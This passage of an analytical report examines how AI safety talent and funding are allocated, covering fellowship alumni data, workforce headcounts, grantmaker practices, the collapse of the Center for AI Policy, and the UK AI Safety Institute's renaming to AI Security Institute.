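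Until 2026, each MATS stream (a mentor or group of mentors) reviewed its own applicants. The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a centralised review. Mentors who choose their own trainees may prefer people who already share their approach. Researchers could test whether reviewers affect the kind of people who advance by comparing the backgrounds of successful applicants before and after the change, if they allowed for differences in who applied.

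Policy fellowships are harder to assess. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the projects of 16 fellows from various professions but doesn't include the number of applicants, so we can't tell from it whether policy places are scarcer than technical ones. The range of programmes seems to be widening. Larkin's directory includes a GovAI track for communications, operations and programme management, a new fellowship for senior security professionals, and a short course for technical people moving into policy.

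### Where alumni go

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, five of which are in the table. Some people appear under more than one programme.

| Fellowship | Main subject | Profiles | Did another fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Technical research | 218 | 20.6% |
| GovAI | Governance | 118 | 20.3% |
| ERA | Technical research and governance | 84 | 29.8% |
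| Talos | European policy | 62 | 32.3% |
| Tarbell | Journalism | 21 | 4.8% |

About 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The compiler found this similar to the rate for MATS. Since more than a quarter of the profiles come from GovAI and Talos, policy fellows probably don't leave the field much more often than technical ones.

The 80% figure is probably too high. The compiler produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and describes it as directional. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and a reader pointed out that MATS reports 446 alumni where the compiler found 218. People who have moved to other careers have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni has the same weakness, because its 123 respondents chose to answer and were disproportionately successful.

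People who move between programmes mostly stay within one track. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a technical bootcamp. GovAI's strongest links were with ERA (13), the policy institute IAPS (9) and Talos (7). The published list only goes down to links of four people, and it shows none between MATS and GovAI. Only one of the 21 Tarbell journalists had done any other fellowship in the sample. Differences in the skills required could explain all of this, but the result is still that few people learn both kinds of work through fellowships.

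However, only 12.4% of fellows had done another fellowship beforehand, so most came from outside these programmes. LinkedIn profiles probably understate earlier training, since people tend to list only their most competitive programmes, but the undercount would have to be very large to reverse this pattern.

### Six hundred technical workers and five hundred others

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in everything else, compared with an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.

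McAleese listed organisations and guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. The technical count included only teams working full-time on AI safety or interpretability, so it left out people who only sometimes do safety research. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team was already larger than the 30 people listed. The non-technical count included policy, governance and advocacy.

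The non-technical workforce grew fivefold in three years and is almost as large as the technical workforce, which doubled over the same period. At face value, this is evidence against the view that technical work crowds out the rest, because a field that treated governance as an afterthought would not be expected to employ so many people outside technical research.

Part of that growth may come from counting more organisations. Of the 489 non-technical workers in McAleese's published table, 294 are at organisations that existed by 2022, when the estimate for the whole non-technical field was 100. Those organisations may have hired quickly, or McAleese may have missed many of their staff the first time. The other 195 are at organisations founded since then, including 85 in publicly funded jobs at the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. Without these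 three bodies, the totals would be 554 technical and 404 non-technical workers.

The table also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 people each. Many people would place both in AI ethics, so counting their staff doesn't readily show that AI safety funders support a broad field. The non-technical count also includes 15 Open Philanthropy employees.

Adding up McAleese's categories gives a more detailed picture:

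| Category | Full-time equivalents | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research (6 each) |
| Governance | 223 | EU AI Office (50), GovAI (40) |
| Advocacy | 79 | PauseAI (20), The Future Society (18) |

Advocacy makes up about 7% of the combined workforce, but the near-even totals obscure this because they group it with the much larger governance sector. Security looks smaller still, but the list omits most people who protect AI companies' systems. Each organisation also has only one category within each half of the count. For example, all 40 Anthropic researchers are listed under interpretability, while DeepMind's interpretability researchers are in a miscellaneous group.

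Areas with equal numbers of workers can have different budgets. Larkin lists a MATS stipend of $1,250 a week and a computing allowance of $2,000 a week, which come to $15,000 and $24,000 over 12 weeks. Policy fellows rarely need the computing allowance. Salaries also differ, especially at AI companies. Transformer puts the median technical salary at OpenAI at about five times the average computer science PhD stipend.

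Headcounts don't show differences in funding per worker, which can be large. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research $36 million, or $3.6 million for each of the 10 workers McAleese lists there. In February 2025, it granted GovAI $3.4 million, or $85,000 for each of 40 workers. The comparison is rough because the grants may cover different periods and Redwood may have planned to hire many more people.

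Costs of this kind could be a reason to fund technical work generously, since experiments can't be run without computing power. The headcount shows that technical work has not completely crowded out governance careers, but a broader definition of AI safety might have led to more of them, or to more jobs in advocacy.

### Standing without journals

Academic researchers traditionally gain standing from journals and conferences, but many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the rationalist community, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment professionally must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum. The site's suggested way to earn it is to post a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong.

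A talented student can satisfy this rule without a degree, but it excludes professors with no interest in LessWrong. People earn membership through what existing members consider alignment work, so a good audit of a welfare system or a well-run public assembly would bring little credit there. How much that matters depends on whether employers and funders consider forum reputations, and Transformer offers no data on that.

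Speed is the main argument for publishing this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science has also worsened, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. Researchers across machine learning now rely on preprints and social media for the same reasons, so alignment researchers are less unusual than their critics suggest.

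Shared context also saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said that choosing someone familiar is much easier than investigating a stranger. This is reasonable for a small team in a hurry, but it disadvantages strangers, who may be better qualified but have no way to prove it. Across many small teams, such decisions could keep a field narrow.

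The defence is stronger for fast publication than for limited readership. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia gave three reasons for avoiding conventional venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Only the last reason is about speed. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, and warns that a small, close-knit group of overlapping authors may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

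Company researchers also face internal review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there, mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Forums at least let outsiders dispute a result within hours. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is also Transformer's main funder, so some criticism of the field's insularity comes from people it supports.

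### Did funders make interpretability fashionable?

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, is the clearest example of a fashionable research area whose popularity is disputed. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Other critics, who work on natural language processing, complain that new trainees ignore mainstream academic venues and rediscover existing methods.

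Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers in the area, gave a more forgiving explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." On this view, a subject can become fashionable without anyone imposing it, because students choose a subject with plenty of mentors, academics move towards the students, and funders find good applicants already there.

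AI safety experts were enthusiastic too. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the research directions they most often named as exciting were mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations (which test a model from the outside) and governance research. The experts may have been following the same fashion as the trainees, but they didn't see governance as a distraction from it.

McAleese's headcount fits Hendrycks's remark about Anthropic better than the one about grantmakers. Anthropic and Goodfire, both companies with private investors, employ 69 of the 122 people in the interpretability category. Grants may still have mattered early by paying to train people whom these companies later hired.

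Some researchers also changed direction when results disappointed them. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. An earlier post in the series had reported negative results for one of the field's leading tools. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

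These changes are evidence against the idea that fashion alone sustained interpretability research, because people who had built careers on the ambitious version gave much of it up. They are also a partial concession to the sceptics, but Anthropic hasn't decided that interpretability was a mistake. Lindsey argues that it has become more necessary, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators need to know what a model was computing when it misbehaved.

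If the popularity of interpretability drew people away from other work, that work was probably other technical research. Transformer reports that demand for advisers pushed some academics from natural language processing into interpretability, and few of them would otherwise have worked on policy or advocacy.

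## What researchers, grantees and grantmakers report

Grant lists and headcounts leave out the emails, interviews and private opinions behind each decision. The people involved can describe these, but most of them also want something, such as a grant, more recruits or a change in the field's priorities. For example, a rejected applicant gave the most detailed public account of how AI safety funders turn people down.

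### Two views from outside

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced its ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research practice, describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

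Ahmed and colleagues looked at four sites: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prizes. Forums and career advice recruit members, and forecasts, papers and prize entries supply the claims that members discuss. Recruitment and research strengthen each other. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings on safety papers posted to the forums. Ahmed and colleagues think many real careers look like this. Prizes are the closest of the four to grantmaking, because a sponsor chooses the question before anyone answers it.

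According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the study found that close networks and shared jargon give a fairly small group a large influence on policy. It also found heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members end up thinking alike.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics or other neighbouring communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than those are. They asked how the AI safety community sustains itself, not whose proposals fail. They also write as critics. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists the AI Now Institute among Ahmed's former employers. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors think "a small cohort of industrialists" constrains what computer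 scientists can publish. But the forums and prize announcements are public, so readers can check much of the study's description.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), philosopher Seth Lazar and sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate. Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They wanted governments to adopt a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, before priorities were settled.

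Sociotechnical researchers can probably find grants more easily than in 2023, through programmes such as the UK's systemic safety grants, the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme and Humanity AI. Such grants often come from programmes that avoid calling the work AI safety. Published safety research has changed less, and only about 1% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined study people.

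### An advocate's complaint

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that lobbied the US Congress with about $2 million in funding. After the main AI safety funders declined to support it, CAIP could no longer pay its staff and stopped work in 2025. Green-Lowe then wrote seven posts about what had gone wrong. His main claims were that funders prefer research to advocacy, judge applications by informal criteria, and come from a single social circle.

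Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. On this view, the researchers' good ideas are "orphaned" because nobody turns them into legislative language or argues for them in Congress. The estimate is plausible, since McAleese's headcount gives a similar ratio of 2.8 to one, although it covers the whole world and uses different categories. Whether that is too many researchers depends on how many ideas are ready for advocates to take up. Green-Lowe says about a dozen are, but a funder who thought most of them were half-finished would want more research first.

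Green-Lowe also estimated that Open Philanthropy was spending more than $100 million a year on AI governance. If that is even roughly right, the foundation was spending several times what the hand-sorted dataset recorded for governance from all funders in 2023, which suggests that governance as a whole was fairly well funded. Green-Lowe's complaint is about how the money was divided, with most going to think tanks and academics and little to campaigners.

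To find out why, Green-Lowe looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) on LinkedIn and in staff biographies. By this count, the funders had four people with a research background for every political advocate, and none of these grantmakers had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview employed someone with a decade of grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation, but in nuclear security. The method is crude, because a short biography may leave out early jobs, and Green-Lowe alone decided who counted as an "academic-style" thinker. Green-Lowe sent the last post to all five funders a week before publication and reported that their corrections did not change the main point.

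The most useful evidence in the series is the rejection emails, which Green-Lowe printed in full. Open Philanthropy wrote that it respected CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. It also applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) organisations like CAIP, which can lobby without limit but whose donors can't deduct their gifts from tax. Longview wrote that its donors couldn't pay for every promising policy project. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter.

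Green-Lowe is right that these emails contain no scores or benchmarks, but Open Philanthropy's reasons concern one organisation's abilities and tax status. In the same email, the foundation praises several other advocacy groups, so there is no sign there that it thought advocacy fell outside AI safety.

A conversation with a Long-Term Future Fund manager comes closer to a dispute about definitions. According to Green-Lowe, the manager objected that CAIP publicly confused unreliable AI with AI that might wipe out humanity, and feared that the group would make its message less clear to gain influence. Green-Lowe had deliberately mentioned lesser risks when talking to congressional staff. CAIP seems to have lost favour with a funder by describing the field too broadly, but the objection may have had nothing to do with the fund's decision to reject its application. That decision came in March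 2024, over a year before the conversation in April 2025. The only account of the objection is from Green-Lowe, whose group was turned down.

### How grantmakers say they choose

Grantmakers largely confirm that they decide informally. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, explains that AI safety grantmakers usually rely on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author, who therefore has no obvious reason to make funders look careless. Because this insider and a rejected applicant describe the same process, the description is probably accurate.

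Coefficient Giving aims for every dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But 80,000 Hours notes that AI safety grants are often hard to judge and that grantmakers do fewer calculations in this area than in some others. They may still estimate smaller things, such as how many people will attend a conference or the chance that a bill passes.

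One Long-Term Future Fund manager suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. Funders could then compare lobbyists and laboratories by micro-dooms averted per dollar. The manager has since concluded that such estimates are too difficult and that funders mostly have to make qualitative judgements. The fund still scores applications. A lead investigator rates each one from −5 to +5, other managers may add ratings, and the average has to pass a threshold, which was 2.9 when Green-Lowe wrote. Each rating is one person's overall impression, so if the managers share a preference for research, averaging their scores won't remove it.

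Green-Lowe had refereed applications for homelessness funding in about 30 US counties and wanted AI safety funders to adopt similar scoring methods. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for supplying the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the referees couldn't count, and everyone could see the results. Green-Lowe estimated that a funder giving $100 million a year could afford to spend at least $600,000, about 5% of a typical administrative budget, to design and explain such criteria.

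One grantmaker replied that groups would chase the points, for example by arranging pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. Green-Lowe would respond by adding points for the quality of the meetings. Another grantmaker said that no functional fund uses formal criteria, but the homelessness programmes are a counterexample.

A deeper difficulty is that, as Green-Lowe explains, AI governance funders get almost no feedback, because nobody can see which grants prevented a disaster. A housing program can count the people who get apartments, but these funders have no comparable evidence that ten meetings are worth more than one paper, so the weights in a scoring system would be guesses. Writing the weights down would still let applicants plan around them and critics dispute them, though it wouldn't necessarily send more money to advocates. Green-Lowe considers advocacy the most effective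 category, and suggests that funders who can't estimate even the rough size of a project's benefits should support every plausible project in it. But those funders would also have trouble knowing which category was most effective.

Where criteria are informal, grantmakers rely heavily on other people's opinions. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists questions for judging an applicant, including how strongly former colleagues endorse the person. One person who recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told CAIP, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." 80,000 Hours reports that grantmakers often say an applicant wouldn't come across well on Capitol Hill. These are reasonable things to ask about a lobbyist, but they favour applicants whose colleagues the funder already knows.

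Some grantmakers state a boundary openly. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, one grantmaker explains a narrow focus on projects that might delay or avert superintelligence that doesn't share human goals. The grantmaker estimates that other problems together pose an existential risk in the low tens of per cent, but that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The strategy limits which harms count much more than which methods do. Ambitious technical work is a high priority and a campaign to slow AI development could also fit, but an audit of a hospital's scheduling software would be excluded.

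### Too few applicants, staff or dollars

In 2024 a reader asked why the Long-Term Future Fund's published grants were nearly all technical when its stated scope included policy and advocacy. A fund manager replied that few people applied for policy or advocacy grants. The manager said that newcomers to policy were often better off joining one of the many good existing organisations than working alone on a grant, whereas there were only a handful of technical organisations to join. The manager added that the fund's association with effective altruism made it awkward to publicise the policy grants it did make. Public lists may therefore understate how much policy work the fund supports.

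This plausibly explains why applications might be mostly technical, but it can't explain the case of CAIP, which did apply. The fund's examples of what it would support at different budget levels also lean towards research. Green-Lowe found about twenty hypothetical grants in them, none for direct political advocacy. That absence could itself discourage advocates from applying.

Larger funders say they lack staff. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. During two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's governance team, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30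 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The shortage of grantmakers once affected technical work just as badly. Ajeya Cotra, who began making technical grants at Open Philanthropy in November 2022, was for a time the only person there whose main job was funding technical research. Critics said the foundation was neglecting technical safety. Her colleague Peter Favaloro agreed that having too few grantmakers had held the foundation back, but said the team had also found surprisingly few excellent technical projects ready for funding. If the foundation had simply preferred technical work, it would probably have assigned more staff to it.

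Most of these sources have reasons to stress the staff shortage. Hazell and 80,000 Hours were trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, and a foundation would rather admit to a staff shortage than to bias. Two things make the claim more credible. When Open Philanthropy opened its governance call, well before closing it, the foundation warned that it might have to pause applications if it ran short of staff. Hazell also conceded in the comments that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly, which is a criticism of a former employer.

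There are so few grantmakers that their choice of subjects to study matters. Hazell estimates that a grantmaker can find exciting opportunities after even a week of studying a neglected subject. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell suggested that the think tank IAPS start a fellowship in practical policy skills and recommended a grant for it. IAPS had already considered the idea, and this persuaded it to go ahead. A grantmaker with a background in community organising might have used the same week to start something quite different.

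Chance also affects which work is funded. Open Philanthropy planned to give the research group Arb $5,000 for an overview of AI safety in 2024 after an employee noticed the project in a blog post by Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund. The project would have qualified for one of the foundation's open calls, but Arb hadn't applied through it. A small project without that publicity could easily have gone without the money.

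Staff time was no longer the obstacle when Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP, because it had already investigated the group thoroughly. In its rejection emails, it said instead that funds for advocacy were limited, partly for tax reasons. A foundation can have more money than it can spend on research and still have very little for groups that lobby. If that was true of Open Philanthropy, CAIP was competing mainly with other lobbying groups, and refusing a grant to an interpretability laboratory would not have saved it. Green-Lowe, however, assumes that Open Philanthropy chose to support a few more researchers instead of CAIP.

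Neither account is enough to show which is right. A grantmaker knows why a proposal failed but can only guess how the foundation would have divided its money if its leaders had valued lobbying more. A rejected applicant doesn't see the competing proposals. To find out, someone would need to see the foundation's internal rankings and its budget for each legal type of organisation, and ask the donors whether they had offered less for lobbying because of the tax rules or because they thought it mattered less.

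### What insiders would fund next

Leaders of the field presumably don't think of AI safety as technical research, since few of them ask for more of it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on extinction risks, asked attendees which areas most needed significantly more resources. Each could choose up to three of 14 areas. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

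The question was about additional money, so respondents may have passed over technical research because it already had plenty. Their answers still strongly suggest that the field's leaders see advocacy as part of the field's work. The risks they were thinking of were all very large, though. In response to a question about harms, 73% wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power.

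Only 59 people agreed to share their answers, and critics in the comments said the organisers had invited people with similar views. One guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and complained that the memos recommended to them beforehand had promoted the concern about seizing power. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. If the sample is biased towards people close to the main funders, the respondents' enthusiasm for advocacy is more surprising.

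There are several reasons campaigners might not have received more money even if everyone involved agreed that campaigning was part of AI safety. A reader of Green-Lowe's last post thought that the most valuable work is increasingly political but that effective altruists are drawn towards political neutrality. A commenter on Hazell's post blamed shares in Anthropic for the lack of grants to campaigns for a pause in AI development, but offered no evidence. Hazell mentioned that a fund's donors sometimes have firm preferences against things its grantmakers would like to support, and knew of grantmakers elsewhere for whom this was a serious problem.

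Donors have since become more willing to fund politics, as their election spending shows. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article about a violent attack by an opponent of AI, argues that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. The field did fund research for years before it spent much on organising, but it would be a stretch to blame one person's violence on a lack of organising grants.

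Some technical researchers also have complaints. Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in May that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambitious research, and thanked people who had taken on hard problems and failed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, answered that it depends on the problem. Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center had attempted its theoretical work, but thought that mechanistic interpretability had probably harmed the field by occupying people who could have done something more useful. Redwood is one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees, so Shlegeris is in a comfortable funding position. But if Braun is right, funders favour projects that produce results soon, which would hurt theorists as much as community organisers. The distinction between technical and civic work would then explain fewer rejections than Green-Lowe's posts imply.

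### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Transformer cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as an example of the close ties between funders, grantees and companies. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former employees of Coefficient Giving and Longview. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer adds that nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI company.

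The field was tiny ten years ago, so people in it would have close ties even if every grant were deserved. Marriages between colleagues also happen in academia, and Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so organisations depend on a few donors and it is hard for anyone to avoid funders they know. The ties show that conflicts of interest are common. To find out whether these conflicts change funding decisions, a researcher would have to compare connected and unconnected applicants with equally good proposals.

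Connections to a funder don't always help an applicant. Someone who has managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund worked at CAIP until February 2024, and the fund rejected CAIP the following month. Green-Lowe repeatedly asked this person for specific criticisms and says the only answer was a general doubt about political advocacy. As with medical reviewers, knowing the work may make a judge better informed without making them more favorable, and the former employee may have seen real weaknesses that an outsider would have missed.

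Regranting relies on personal connections by design. A donor gives several people a budget each to grant to projects they choose. Manifund publishes its regrantors' names and reasons, and one describes being "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Another, Lauren Mangla, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and noted that Lightcone has a harder time raising money from "the usual suspects". Mangla also named an employer, so readers can look for a conflict of interest. Regrantors may share a social circle with the large funders and still support projects that those funders turn down.

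The FTX Future Fund, a large donor that collapsed in 2022, kept its regrantors' names private. In a November 2026 discussion titled *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) recalled hearing that groups of friends had started performing for the people with money, and that one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and anonymous, so they are more useful as reasons to investigate than as evidence of how often such things happen. Chen replied that the secrecy was meant to prevent this kind of distortion and may not have worked. Chen thought the fund's worst errors were failures to support good projects.

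Young fears that the freewheeling habits of 2022 are coming back and wants stronger rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. Young suggests running prediction markets on whether evaluators at Lightcone Commons will fail to disclose an important conflict, and also wants investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for grants to investigate funders, including Lightcone Commons itself. Chen has proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and publish its reasoning. The court would give applicants somewhere to complain if they suspected that a friendship had decided a grant, an option CAIP did not have.

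In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) starts with the field's dependence on AI wealth, which Stan also worried about when discussing share listings. Chen wrote the questions for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. Chen first asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Claude estimated 10% when one commenter asked it, but the commenter thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so a crash could hit several of the field's main donors at once.

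Another commenter wondered whether this would matter much, because safety funding might be worth less if AI progress stalled. That may be true of research on superintelligence, since researchers would have more time. It is less true of work on AI systems that hospitals, employers and welfare offices already use, since those systems would stay in use even if share prices fell.

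## What happened when names changed and funders disappeared

When an organisation changes its name or suddenly loses a funder, researchers can compare it with its own past. Comparing laboratories with campaign groups is weaker evidence, because they differ in costs and skills as well as in how well they fit a definition of AI safety.

But other things often change at the same time. Politicians usually rename an institute because they already want something different from it, so the new name and the new budget may both result from an earlier decision. A funder's bankruptcy is easier to interpret, as long as the work it funded didn't cause it. If a new name affects funding, the funding should change after the name does, and similar organisations that kept their names shouldn't see the same change.

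### From safety to security in London

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced models. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic ones. The institute planned to test for weak safeguards, loss of human control, abilities that could help attackers, and effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and loss of privacy. The launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also listed bias among the risks to explore.

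Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed risks the institute would concentrate on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

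The 2023 plans contradict Hogarth if he meant that bias was never in scope. Ten days later, the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) claimed only that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. That could have been true all along, since the institute could have included bias in its plans but given it little attention. Working out what the institute gave up would require knowing how much bias testing it had done by February 2025.

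In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave two reasons for the change: the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. The second is a good reason for a funder to do more security work, but not to drop bias. Kyle wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 of government money, so it offered bias researchers no new funding.

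The renaming may also have had political reasons. At the AI summit in Paris, which ended three days earlier, US vice-president JD Vance had criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the closing declaration. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's announcement was similar in tone to other calls for less caution about AI. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government that wanted both American goodwill and investment from AI companies had reasons to prefer the word "security", regardless of what the institute was testing.

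Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the UK's AI Security Institute had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory because it thinks using the most advanced models in defence creates its own security risks.

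The new name also didn't match the government's earlier usage. In 2023 the government had used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, which would not have included testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under Kyle, "security" covered serious risks to the public in general, and both the letter and the ministerial statement still included dangers from the models themselves.

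### The British institute's money and staff

The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed more than 100 technical researchers and a budget of £66 million per financial year.

The institute's budget did not rise sharply when its name changed. In 2023 the government promised to keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level through the end of the decade if the institute still needed the money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute received £240 million in the government's 2025 settlement. Such settlements cover three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment, so this is £60–80 million a year, close to what the institute already had.

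A larger increase came in October 2026, 20 months after the renaming, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to growing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. Ministers would have faced the same incidents under the institute's old name. The word "security" in its new name may have made it easier to include the institute in a package with cyber defence, but the timing suggests that the incidents mattered more.

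| | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 23 in early 2024, with a target of 50–60 | More than 100 |
| Budget | £100 million to start, then a promise of steady yearly funding | £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Effects on society | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, trust in institutions | Manipulation, self-harm, schools, failures in critical services |
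| Crime | One of several kinds of misuse to test for | A dedicated team |
| Grants to outsiders | Systemic safety: £4 million in the first phase | Challenge Fund: £5 million; Alignment Project: £27 million, partly from partners |

The institute moved staff towards work on crime. By July 2025 it was advertising for someone to lead its criminal misuse work, according to UKTN (2025), which also reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had objected to the new remit. But much of the 2023 agenda on society survived. The AI Security Institute set up a team on societal resilience, citing problems such as chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermine learning in schools. Neither is a national security problem in the ordinary sense. Bias and discrimination are the clearest omissions from the later lists of research areas.

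### Grants before and after

The renaming interrupted the systemic safety programme, which funded work on protecting society's institutions rather than improving models. The institute had said in the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) that it expected to make about 20 exploratory awards and would then invite bids for larger projects. Its name changed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute after researchers had applied but before it announced the winners.

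More than 300 applicants competed for the grants, and outside reviewers shortlisted 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The 20 winning projects included risk training for union workers, a study of AI in judicial decisions, and research on privacy problems with smart wearables. One winner was called *Work for AI Safety*. The institute evidently still funded social research after its name changed, but reviewers had drawn up the shortlist under the old rules, and rejecting everything on it would have been awkward.

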